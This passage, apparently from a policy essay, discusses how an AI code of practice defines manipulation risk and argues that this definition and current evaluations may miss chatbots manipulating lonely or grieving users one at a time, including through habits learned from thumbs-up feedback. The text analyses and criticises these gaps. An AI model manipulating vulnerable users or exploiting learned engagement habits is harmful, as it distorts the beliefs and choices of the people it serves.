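The code defines this risk as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That definition fits an election campaign better than the manipulation of one lonely user, although a chatbot that manipulated millions of lonely people one at a time might qualify. A developer could also dispute the word "strategic", much like "purposefully" in Article 5 of the AI Act, by arguing that a habit learned from thumbs-up clicks is not a strategy.

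A developer could therefore run careful experiments on policy, finance and health, as Google DeepMind did, and learn almost nothing about how its chatbot treats someone who is grieving. To test that, it would need conversations in which people disclose a weakness, return over several weeks and try to leave.
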